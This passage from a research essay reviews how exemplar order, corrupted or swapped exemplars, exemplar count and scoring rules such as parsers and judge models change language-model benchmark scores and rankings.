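The limit is lower for scores far from 50%. However the flips are spread over the items, if they are independent they can't produce a standard deviation above

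$$\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}}$$

where *S* is the average score. This is the ordinary standard error that evaluation software already prints. So if scores vary more between orders than the standard error allows, something is moving items together. For Llama 3 8B on DBPedia, the limit is about 2.1 points and the order sensitivity is 8.8.

Li and colleagues balanced their classification tests by repeating items with rare labels. Copies of one item flip together, which raises the limit. If every item appeared twice, the limit would be 0.0316 instead of 0.0224, and only the smaller DeepSeek model would exceed it. But the largest order effects are on DBPedia and AG News, which Lu and colleagues list as already balanced, so these two datasets should have needed little repetition.

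The search for good orders also tests whether flips are independent across items. If they were, an order that did well on the development items would have done so by luck, and it would do no better than average on the test items. On NYT-Topics, a set of newspaper articles, the chosen orders beat the average by 4.7 points across 12 models, so much of the effect must be shared between items. On GSM8K the gain was 1.7 points across 11 models, and for some it was close to zero. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy rose only from 20.9% to 21.4%, which is about what independent flips would produce.

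The distinction matters because a longer test reduces only one kind of error. If 26% of items are coin flips, the standard deviation across orders is 1.1 points on 500 items, 0.36 on 5,000 and 0.11 on 50,000, because lucky and unlucky flips increasingly cancel. But if an order lowers the chance of success by one point on every item, the score drops by about one point however long the test is. Averaging out such a shift requires running several orders.

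Even a weak correlation between items has a large effect on the standard deviation of the score. Suppose 40% of 500 items are coin flips. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 1.41 points. If each pair has a correlation of 0.0047, it rises to 1.97 points, the average that Li and colleagues found. With that correlation, using ten times as many items would reduce it only to 1.44 points.

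Individual results can change while the average stays the same. When Gao and Gao shuffled the exemplars, the average margin in favour of the correct label did not change, but the margin on half of the prompts moved by more than one nat, which changes the odds of the correct label by a factor of more than 2.7. These changes may be independent, or they may come from a shared bias towards one label, which would raise the margin on items where that label is correct and lower it by as much on the others. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports a similar contrast from shuffling answer options instead of exemplars. About 54% of a Llama model's answers changed with each of two prompt styles, but a measure of position bias was 5.56 with one style and 0.81 with the other.

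Order effects can also change which of two models looks better. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a good order for one model is no better than average for another. If so, and if each model has an order sensitivity of 1.97 points, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points across orders. A three-point lead under a single order could then easily be due to that order.

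### Larger models and longer prompts

No published study seems to have measured how much performance varies across random exemplar orders on the leading models of late 2026. Some new few-shot studies still leave order out. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), for instance, acknowledges that order affects performance but calls it out of scope.

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. They tested prompts with up to 128 exemplars, running each set in five random orders. On classification tasks, results varied little across orders when there were many exemplars, as earlier work had found. They report that this variation grew as they added exemplars on reasoning tasks, where each exemplar included a worked solution.

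Repeating the experiment with new exemplars gave a less regular pattern. For Qwen2.5-14B on geometry problems, the standard deviation rose from 0.83 points with 16 exemplars to 1.58 with 90. For Qwen3-14B on number theory, it fell from 0.86 with 16 to 0.76 with 128. Five orders give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so neither change is strong evidence on its own. The result for Llama 3.1 8B on geometry is clearer. With 32 exemplars, its accuracy averaged 22% with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. At that accuracy, answers flipping independently between right and wrong could produce a standard deviation of only about four points, even on a test as small as 100 problems.

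Chung and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, but with orders of their own design. One order moved gradually between similar problems and methods, while the other kept similar problems together but moved between them abruptly. With the same 16 geometry exemplars, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with the gradual order and 72.7% with the abrupt one. With 128 exemplars, the scores were 75.1% and 74.5%. So order can still matter for a much stronger model than those Li and colleagues tested. But two orders chosen to differ are weak evidence of how much scores typically vary across random orders, and the published table gives only one score per order at each number of exemplars.

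The gradual order may also have helped the model learn the method better by putting easier examples first. If so, an evaluator who defines the trait as what a model can do with the information in its prompt could count part of the eight points as a real gain.

Research on the position of correct answers gives some reason to expect that reordering exemplars affects large models less. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and compared the scores. With no exemplars, the gap between the best and worst position was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

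Exemplars sometimes made this bias worse. Adding five exemplars with direct answers increased the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2. This may be because some letters were correct more often than others in the exemplars, which would be the majority-label bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. For GPT-5.2, the gap fell slightly to 2.2 points with direct answers, but it was 8.1 points when the five exemplars included step-by-step reasoning.

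## Corrupting and replacing the exemplars

### What a wrong label leaves in place

An exemplar that wrongly marks Venus as the planet closest to the Sun still shows that the questions are about general knowledge, that each has four options and that the answer is a single letter. A model that can already name the capital of Italy may need nothing more to answer a test question about it.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) measured how much the pairing of inputs with labels matters. They tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 exemplars. When they replaced every exemplar's label with one drawn at random from the possible labels, scores dropped by zero to five points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and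 most models still did clearly better than with no exemplars.

They then removed other kinds of information. They scored each model with a direct method, which picks the most probable label given the input, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable.

| What the exemplars show | How Min and colleagues removed it | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Which label goes with which input | Random labels | 0 to 5 points |
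| What the inputs look like | Sentences from an unrelated collection of text | 3 to 16 points |
| Which labels are possible | Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| That inputs and labels come in pairs | Inputs alone, or labels alone | All or nearly all of the benefit of having exemplars |

The losses from unrelated sentences and random words come on top of the loss from random labels. Some effects were large, although a tester in 2022 could reasonably have concluded from the averages that a few labelling errors in the exemplars hardly matter. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases. The experiments also left out tasks with free-text answers.

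### Why larger models follow wrong labels more

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the exemplars' labels instead of randomizing them, so that every positive film review was labeled "negative" and vice versa. They did not change the test items' labels. A model should therefore keep its usual accuracy if it ignores the exemplars' labels and get nearly everything wrong if it follows them perfectly.

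The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. Small models' accuracy changed little. The original GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not below it, which suggests that they stopped relying on what they had learned in training but did not adopt the reversed rule.

This is compatible with the earlier result. In a task with two labels, about half of all random labels are correct, so random labels give a model no consistent rule to learn, whereas flipped labels give it a consistent but wrong one.

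Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that explain the difference. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the exemplars and using existing knowledge to do it. Task learning means picking up a new rule from the input-label pairs. They measured recognition alone by using random labels. They measured learning alone by removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols such as numbers, so a model could succeed only by learning which symbol went with which kind of input.

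With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of exemplars. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about ten points above guessing with eight exemplars. When arbitrary symbols replaced the labels, accuracy rose steeply with both model size and the number of exemplars. The largest GPT-3 needed only 16 exemplars to do as well with symbols as with correct labels. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested had at most 13 billion parameters, so they probably relied mainly on recognition, which would explain why random labels barely lowered their accuracy.

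When the exemplars' labels are flipped, a model that learns better from them gets a lower score. A leaderboard run with such exemplars would rank text-davinci-002 below models that can't learn from exemplars. In the factor model, the loading would be negative.

Two models of the same size can react very differently to the same labelling error, depending on their training. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that Google had trained further to follow instructions. With all labels flipped, accuracy fell as low as 31% for the original models, but never below guessing for the instruction-tuned ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) showed that training models on exemplars with arbitrary symbols as labels restored their ability to follow flipped labels.

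### Newer evidence on noise

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the flipping experiment on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% accuracy over eight tasks with no exemplars, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. Its accuracy on film reviews (SST-2) fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, which is close to chance, as with the original GPT-3.

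The model's accuracies suggest that it followed the flipped labels on about half of the reviews. The paper instead concludes that models of this size cannot learn a reversed rule at all, because its "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. The accuracies are better evidence, because that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can do that, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

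The study's results on QQP, a dataset that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, illustrate task recognition well. Llama scored 40.6% with no exemplars, 78.4% with correctly labelled ones and 71.6% with flipped labels, so wrong labels gave most of the benefit of right ones. The score below 50% on a two-label task suggests that the model was strongly biased towards one answer without exemplars, and any exemplars that showed both labels may have reduced that bias.

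In tasks with worked solutions, the number of bad exemplars seems to matter a great deal. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, corrupted either the final answers or the reasoning. On GSM8K, for example, they replaced correct answers with random numbers, or swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division in the working. Neither change made much difference with four or five exemplars, but with 40, each roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on a set of questions about dates.

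The effect of corrupting the answers also depended on the type of answer. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, so the answer is always yes or no. Reversing the exemplars' answers made the models reverse their own, even at eight billion parameters, while corrupting the reasoning did little harm. Replacing GSM8K answers with random numbers gave the models no rule to copy, so accuracy fell more gradually.

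In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied misleading examples in a more controlled setting. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict values of linear and quadratic functions. At test time, they put linear examples before quadratic ones and asked for a quadratic prediction. Adding linear examples generally increased the errors, while adding quadratic examples reduced them with diminishing returns. How well a model recovered depended on the order in which it was trained on the two kinds of function. The effect can therefore occur without any language or knowledge being involved, though these toy models can't be used to estimate its size in a commercial model.

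Something similar happens when a conversation contains earlier mistakes, which resemble wrong labels because a chat template presents exemplars as earlier exchanges. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt spatial-reasoning problems 50 times each, with and without mistakes earlier in the conversation. After two mistaken answers from the assistant, the correlation between problems' success rates with and without the mistakes was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. So the problems GPT-4.1 normally solved were not reliably the ones it solved after the mistakes. A low correlation can also arise when most problems have similar success rates, so these figures don't directly measure how much the mistakes hurt performance.

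### Correct exemplars can also mislead

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed the exemplars but kept every label correct. In film reviews, they changed "can say" a film is wonderful to "can't say" and switched the label from positive to negative. The test items remained ordinary reviews. Editing all 32 exemplars this way reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 98.2% to 66.0% and Llama-2-7B's from 96.4% to 56.9%.

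Replacing exemplars with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, harmed performance only mildly, so the edited reviews did more than dilute the useful examples. Qiu and colleagues think the models treated reversal by negation as part of the task and applied it to reviews where it didn't belong.

The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed. Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern on logic puzzles when they added irrelevant facts to the exemplars and shuffled their premises. On the hard puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9% and Qwen2.5-14B from 74.5% to 67.6%, but Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. This is some of the best evidence that newer and larger open models are less sensitive to the exemplars' content, at least when the labels are correct.

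The position of the edited reviews also mattered, but its effect varied by model. When 24 of the 32 exemplars were edited, Llama-2-7B did worse with them at the end of the prompt (77.6%) than at the start (81.1%). Llama-3.1-8B did much worse with them at the start (83.4%) than at the end (97.1%), and Qwen2.5-3B also did worse with them at the start. A tester trying to minimize the harm from doubtful exemplars would therefore need to choose their position based on the model.

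### Swapping one set for another

Swapping one good set of exemplars for another is a more realistic problem than flipping labels, because every laboratory has to choose a set, and none would knowingly publish a score from flipped labels. In small and medium-sized models, the choice of set changes scores about as much as the order of the exemplars does, or slightly more.

In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model with eight sets of exemplars on three benchmarks: Winogrande (identifying what an ambiguous word refers to), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Scores with the best and worst sets differed by 7 to 12 points in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and the standard deviations were 2 to 4 points.

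They also compared the best run with the worst in each combination and found a significant difference every time, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.047. This overstates the evidence. If all eight sets were equally good and the scores varied only by chance, comparing the best run with the worst would still find a "significant" difference about half the time.

Eight runs form 28 pairs, so the simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 28, which gives about 0.0018. Only the two 12-point gaps have p-values below that threshold. The other four gaps, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.047, could easily be due to chance.

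The Winogrande and HellaSwag tests were also short, with only 100 items each. If a model averages 85% on 100 items, answers that flip independently between sets can produce a standard deviation of up to 3.6 points. On the 500 items of MMLU-Pro, the limit would be 1.6 points. Some of the variation may also come from randomness in the models' output. So GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 probably react to the choice of exemplars, but gaps of seven to 12 points are not a reliable estimate of the effect on a long test.

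In a separate analysis of open models, Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether the same exemplar sets suit different models. Correlations between models' scores across the sets were mostly low, and the correlation between Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B was negative and moderately strong. They interpret this as a sign that different exemplars work best for different models. But noise alone would also produce low correlations, and with only eight sets, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 in size to be distinguishable from zero.

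Whatever the cause, a low correlation makes comparisons less reliable. If two models' scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ across sets and a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the gap between them is

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Li, Wu and colleagues use this to calculate how often the weaker model would score higher. The table gives the results of their method for two models whose scores each have a standard deviation of three points, when one model is truly three points better.

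| Correlation across sets | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that a single set gives the wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 points | 6% |
| 0 | 4.2 points | 24% |
| −0.5 | 5.2 points | 28% |

When two models' scores are highly correlated across exemplar sets, a hard set lowers both and usually leaves their ranking unchanged. With no correlation, one test in four would pick the wrong model. Among seven open models tested on HellaSwag, Qwen2.5-7B ranked anywhere from first to sixth as the exemplars, option labels and task wording varied. Li, Wu and colleagues propose drawing new exemplars for every item, which is one way to separate sources of variation.

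### How many exemplars, including none

Adding a few exemplars to a prompt that had none changes more than swapping one set for another, because the added exemplars show the model the format and the possible answers. This often helps in classification. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that four exemplars improved GPT-5.2's results mostly by 1 to 3%, while Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%. Switching from zero to four exemplars would therefore shrink GPT-5.2's lead over Qwen3-8B even though neither model had changed.

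But exemplars can lower classification scores. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.907 with no exemplars, 0.635 with two and about 0.78 with five or eight. Llama 4 Scout also scored highest with none. Anyone who tested Llama 3.3 only with two and eight exemplars would conclude that exemplars help it.

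In mathematics, the exemplars' style of answer may matter more than their number. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, used three exemplars with bare answers. These exemplars lowered scores in mathematics and science but improved question answering and summaries for most models. The paper suggests that bare answers discouraged the models from reasoning step by step, though it didn't test this by adding the missing steps. *TEMPER* (2026) included worked steps, but the instruction-tuned open models it tested still averaged 74.9% on GSM8K with eight exemplars and 80.9% with none. It suggests that the exemplars' simple solutions held the models to a simpler style of reasoning than their own.

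Adding exemplars can make random sets differ less in their effects, but it can also compound any flaw the exemplars share. If a prompt's effect were the average of its exemplars' effects, differences between random sets would shrink with the square root of their size, so sets of 64 would vary a quarter as much as sets of four. Rød and colleagues cite work by Baek and others suggesting that careful selection matters less when a prompt has room for many examples. However, averaging can't remove anything the exemplars have in common. The 40 corrupted solutions in Yang and colleagues' experiment did more damage than four or five because they all led the model away from sound reasoning. Krishna Kumar likewise found that one flipped film review lowered Llama's score by five to ten points, while eight lowered it by more than 40.

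Prompt length can also lower accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) examined tasks where exemplars already did worse than plain step-by-step prompting. Replacing random exemplars with ones retrieved for each problem cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved exemplars were much longer, and using fewer of them to match the total length of the random set brought accuracy back to about 68.1%. A tester who didn't check length would have attributed the drop to the exemplars' content.

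### Exemplars and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often do worse with exemplars. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For each test question, they retrieved similar problems with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to use as exemplars, so missing or weak reasoning in the exemplars could not explain a drop in accuracy. One exemplar lowered AIME accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the losses were 1 to 5% with one exemplar and 4 to 8% with three.

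The models sometimes copied steps from the exemplar as if it were the same problem. In other cases they drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one problem, the task was to find ways to choose chairs so that no chosen chair had two chosen neighbours. The exemplar dealt with forbidden pairs, and the model forbade any two adjacent chairs, which is a much stricter rule.

Retrieving similar problems makes this kind of copying more likely, so randomly drawn exemplars might do less harm. When the researchers removed the exemplars after the reasoning stage, before the model wrote its final answer, accuracy improved but was still lower than with no exemplars at all. The exemplars must therefore have damaged the reasoning as well as the final answer.

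*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports similar losses with worked examples taken from the datasets. Even with model-written examples, the most advanced reasoning model it considered was less accurate than with no exemplars. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in worlds with altered rules, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 1.00 without exemplars and between 0.88 and 0.98 with them. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek stopped using few-shot prompts to evaluate its reasoning models because of such losses, and OpenAI's guidance for its reasoning models recommends against step-by-step prompting.

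Exemplars don't always hurt these models, though. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 sort Amazon reviews into five levels, and the model's accuracy rose from 76.8% with no exemplars to 91.3% with 30. Exemplars probably help here because they show where reviewers draw the line between four stars and five, which a model can't work out by reasoning alone. A competition problem, by contrast, contains everything a strong solver needs, so a solution to some other problem is at best a hint.

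This makes it harder to choose a standard number of exemplars. A base model may need five exemplars to give a sensible answer, but the same five may lower the score of the reasoning model built on it. Using the same prompt for both is consistent, but it doesn't put their scores on the same scale.

### A changed instrument or different information

One way to test whether exemplars do more than clarify the answer format is to check whether they help only where they contain something the model needs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on real images and on images altered to contradict ordinary knowledge. Without exemplars, the models often assigned almost no probability to the correct count in an altered image. With 16 exemplars, that probability rose sharply, while the probabilities for real images hardly moved. If the exemplars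 had only clarified the answer format, they should have helped with both kinds of image.

Another way is to use a rule that the model can't have known beforehand. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to predict positions in a network of fruit names that existed only in the prompt, with reasoning turned off or down and answers capped at 16 tokens. GPT-6.1-Terra's accuracy rose with the number of exemplars and passed 80% at 32. The gain was clearly larger than the model could have achieved by ruling out unlikely answers, so the exemplars were helping it use the network. If the trait is defined as what a model can do with the information it has, the higher score is a real improvement. So are DeepSeek-R1's gain on Amazon reviews and the gains of Pan and colleagues' models that learned arbitrary symbols.

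Flipping the labels lowers the score, but it also belongs here because text-davinci-002 was mostly applying the rule in its prompt when its score fell to 22.5%.

Score differences between ordinary exemplar sets are better attributed to the instrument. How well GPT-4o does with one particular set out of eight arbitrary ones is of no interest in itself, so variation between the sets is error even if one happens to contain a helpful hint. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* recovered accuracy by shortening the prompt, which also points to the instrument, since the model could evidently solve the problems it had been missing.

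Accuracy can drop for several reasons at once, and the number of exemplars at which it drops may help to separate them. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) found that in three models a single exemplar caused 86 to 100% of the total loss, even though their answers remained well formed. This suggests that the exemplars had disrupted the classification itself. Two smaller models lost almost nothing with the first exemplar and then declined as their output became increasingly malformed, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could still classify the images.

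Worked solutions that hurt a reasoning model are the hardest case, because they are correct and relevant but the model uses them badly. They distort a measurement of the ability to solve competition problems, so a tester measuring that ability should leave them out. But if the test is meant to measure the ability to learn from someone else's solution, the lower score is accurate, and leaving the exemplars out would hide a real weakness.

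## When the scoring rule creates the shift

The examples in a prompt show a model how to write an answer as well as how to find it. Changing the examples can therefore change the form of an answer that is still correct. If the scoring program misreads the new form, the score drops even though the model solved just as many items.

### From output to mark

Scoring by option likelihoods, as in LM Evaluation Harness's multiple-choice mode, counts the most probable option as the answer, so the model does not need to write one. First-token reading is a shortcut that compares only the probabilities that the next token (a word or part of a word) is "A", "B", "C" or "D". If almost all the probability is on "The" as the start of the answer, the comparison between letters depends on the small remainder, which may favour a different option from the one the model would have gone on to write.

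Other methods require the model to write an answer. Exact match accepts the answer only if it equals the key. A softer variant counts the words the answer shares with the key, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the key is "50 years". A parser searches a longer output for the answer, for instance by looking for a fixed phrase. With a judge model, another language model receives the question, the key and the output, and labels the answer as matching or not.

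Suppose a test question says that a box holds 12 pencils and half of them are red, then asks how many are red. Two exemplar sets contain the same problems, but the solutions in set A end with "The answer is" and a number, while those in set B end by checking the result. A model that copies these endings might write "Half of 12 is 6. The answer is 6." after set A and "Half of 12 is 6, so 6 are red. Check: 6 + 6 = 12." after set B.

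| Scoring rule | Mark after set A | Mark after set B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output must equal "6" | Wrong | Wrong |
| Number after "The answer is" | Right | Wrong, no answer found |
| Last number in the output | Right | Wrong, reads 12 |
| Judge model with the key "6" | Right | Right, if the judge makes no mistake |

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found this problem in two open evaluation programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct. Both took the last number in an output as the answer to a GSM8K problem, although models often put their final answer in a box and then kept writing. In one case, a model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the program recorded 12.

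Under the last-number rule, models scored higher with eight exemplars than with none. When Cheng and colleagues took the boxed number as the answer instead, the scores without exemplars rose above all the others. That comparison was unfair because they had changed the rule only for those scores. But when they later applied the new rule to every condition, exemplars still gave most of the stronger models no benefit on GSM8K or MATH. Under the last-number rule, exemplars with the question and working masked by "xxx" still gave some benefit, but only if the phrase "So the answer is" remained.

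Exemplars did help some weaker models, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, even with the corrected rule, so their gain did not come only from formatting. Nearly equal scores can also hide changes in individual answers. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times, so about 14% of the problems switched between right and wrong.

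### The argument that sensitivity is an artefact

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that likelihood scoring and rigid matching cause much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied in details such as the wording of the instruction and whether the options had letters or numbers. They compared conventional scoring with scoring by Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge.

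The largest change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When Gemma-2 was scored by option likelihoods, its accuracy across templates ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge scored its written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. The standard deviation for the much older Llama-2-7B-Chat also fell, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the result doesn't depend on recent improvements in models.

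Rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 if every template produces the same ranking. Each row compares the same models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Conventional method | Correlation with that method | Correlation with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Option likelihoods | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Option likelihoods | 0.42 | 0.74 |
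| GPQA Diamond | Option likelihoods | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA, questions about stories | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Parser that recognizes equivalent expressions | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, had no conventional scoring method, and the correlation with a judge was 0.81. The multiple-choice rows cover only the four open models, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four is enough to lower the correlation to 0.8. An average of 0.50 on GPQA still means that the ranking often changed.

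The multiple-choice comparison also changed more than the scoring method, because the models wrote answers for the judge but not for the likelihood method. The gain in stability may come from letting the models write, and an ordinary parser might have done as well as the judge. This is plausible because a careful parser matched the judge on MATH.

MATH is also the only benchmark on which Hua and colleagues changed the exemplars along with the template. Scores varied little under either method, so the judge could make them almost no more stable. This is good evidence that a careful parser can give stable few-shot scores, but not that bad scoring caused the exemplar effects in other studies. Bad scoring probably did cause some of those effects. The early order effects in GPT-3, for example, came from comparing label probabilities, and moving the cut-off between labels removed many of the errors.

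Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA, and the paper treats these results as high agreement. But people can recognize a right answer in any format, so apart from occasional marking errors, the model's answers to the other 27% of questions really did change between right and wrong. The average score stayed almost the same because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

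### Which later findings survive

Two large studies from 2026 still report substantial shifts. Both changed the test questions rather than the examples in the prompt, so they can show whether sensitivity persists under better scoring, but not how large the effect of changing the examples is.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, odd spacing, quotation marks and other changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful word-level change lowered average accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. The models wrote their answers and put the chosen letter in a tag, and a parser read only the tag. Hua and colleagues' objection to likelihood scoring therefore doesn't apply, but their objection to rigid matching does, because a correct answer outside the tag gets no credit.

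The finding for Opus 4.5 holds up best. In a separate analysis of typos, extra spaces and missing function words, Romanou and colleagues left out questions where the parser found no answer. Accuracy still fell from 92.0% to 89.2%, and from 93.0% to 90.6% when the model reasoned step by step.

The scoring rule probably produced some of the largest reported shifts. When Romanou and colleagues put five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% without exemplars and from 33.1% to 10.7% with them. Guessing among four or five options would give 20 to 25%, so a score of 10.7% suggests that the parser found no answer in many outputs. The exemplars may have contributed to this, because they followed the default layout of LM Evaluation Harness, which typically shows a bare answer, while a separate instruction asked for the answer in a tag. A model that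 copied the exemplars would have omitted the tag, and the parser would have missed its answer.

The GSM8K results look doubtful for a similar reason. Llama-3.3-70B scored only 53.8% on the unchanged problems, whereas the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 86% under Cheng and colleagues' corrected rule. The larger model is very unlikely to be worse at grade-school mathematics, so the parser probably missed many right answers. If so, nobody can tell how much of Qwen-32B's 44.6-point drop after padding was due to worse mathematics.

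HumanEval, a programming benchmark, is different because it runs the model's code. Word-level changes to the prompt, such as typos and split words, cut Llama-3.3-70B's success rate from 47.6% to 1.8%. Models copied the broken words into their code, writing things like `return numbe r`. The code does fail, so the scores are correct, but they measure whether the model repairs broken names more than whether it can program.

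Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, and that prompt changes accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most of these models. Both figures count unread answers as wrong. Padding with quotation marks or newlines disturbed the rankings most and also produced the strongest signs of unread answers, so the true figures may be lower.

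Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models without exemplars. They had a language model replace words with synonyms or rearrange sentences, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, which they scored by exact match, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points and rearrangement by 1.6.

Rewording can make a question harder, and better scoring wouldn't fix this problem with the MMLU drop. In the paper's own example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the rewording changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so the new item is harder for any model that learned the name. This may also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU, since they have learned more such names. The ranking of the 23 models hardly changed, as one would expect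 if the rewording had made the test harder for nearly all of them.

Kostić and colleagues used three scoring rules on SQuAD, where models find the answer to a question in a passage. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average score by about 4.2 points with exact match, 3.4 with word overlap and 1.8 with a measure of similarity in meaning. Some of the shift therefore remains under a more lenient rule. But the similarity measure gives wrong answers partial credit, which compresses all differences, so the smaller drop doesn't prove that more than half of the 4.2-point drop was a scoring error.

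A judge scored AMEGA, a test of clinical advice with a maximum of 50 points. Synonyms lowered scores by an average of 1.25 points, and the drop was statistically significant for nine of the 23 models. The effect is small, but neither likelihood scoring nor rigid matching can explain it.

The objection applies most directly to *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026). The study gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models and read the probabilities of the answer symbols. In most models, switching the symbols, for example from 1–5 to A–E, or rewording the task instruction changed the answers more than paraphrasing the questions did. Schwager, Hau and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities can differ from written answers and leave open whether the effect would persist if the answers were read another way.

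### Judges have prompts too

A judge model can recognize answers that a parser misses, but the wording of its prompt can affect its verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models the same items with two wordings of the prompt, such as asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated the same wording to subtract each judge's ordinary inconsistency.

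Rewording lowered agreement by a further 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points when they judged facts. Much of the difference came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the ratings into high or low, the drop for coherence shrank to 7.4 points. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller experiment with two judges and ten questions, found that two equivalent prompts produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases.

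These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary benchmarks, because comparing an answer with a key is easier than judging it without one. The choice of judge can still matter. Hua and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when the model judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Most of the model's apparent sensitivity to the template therefore came from the judge.

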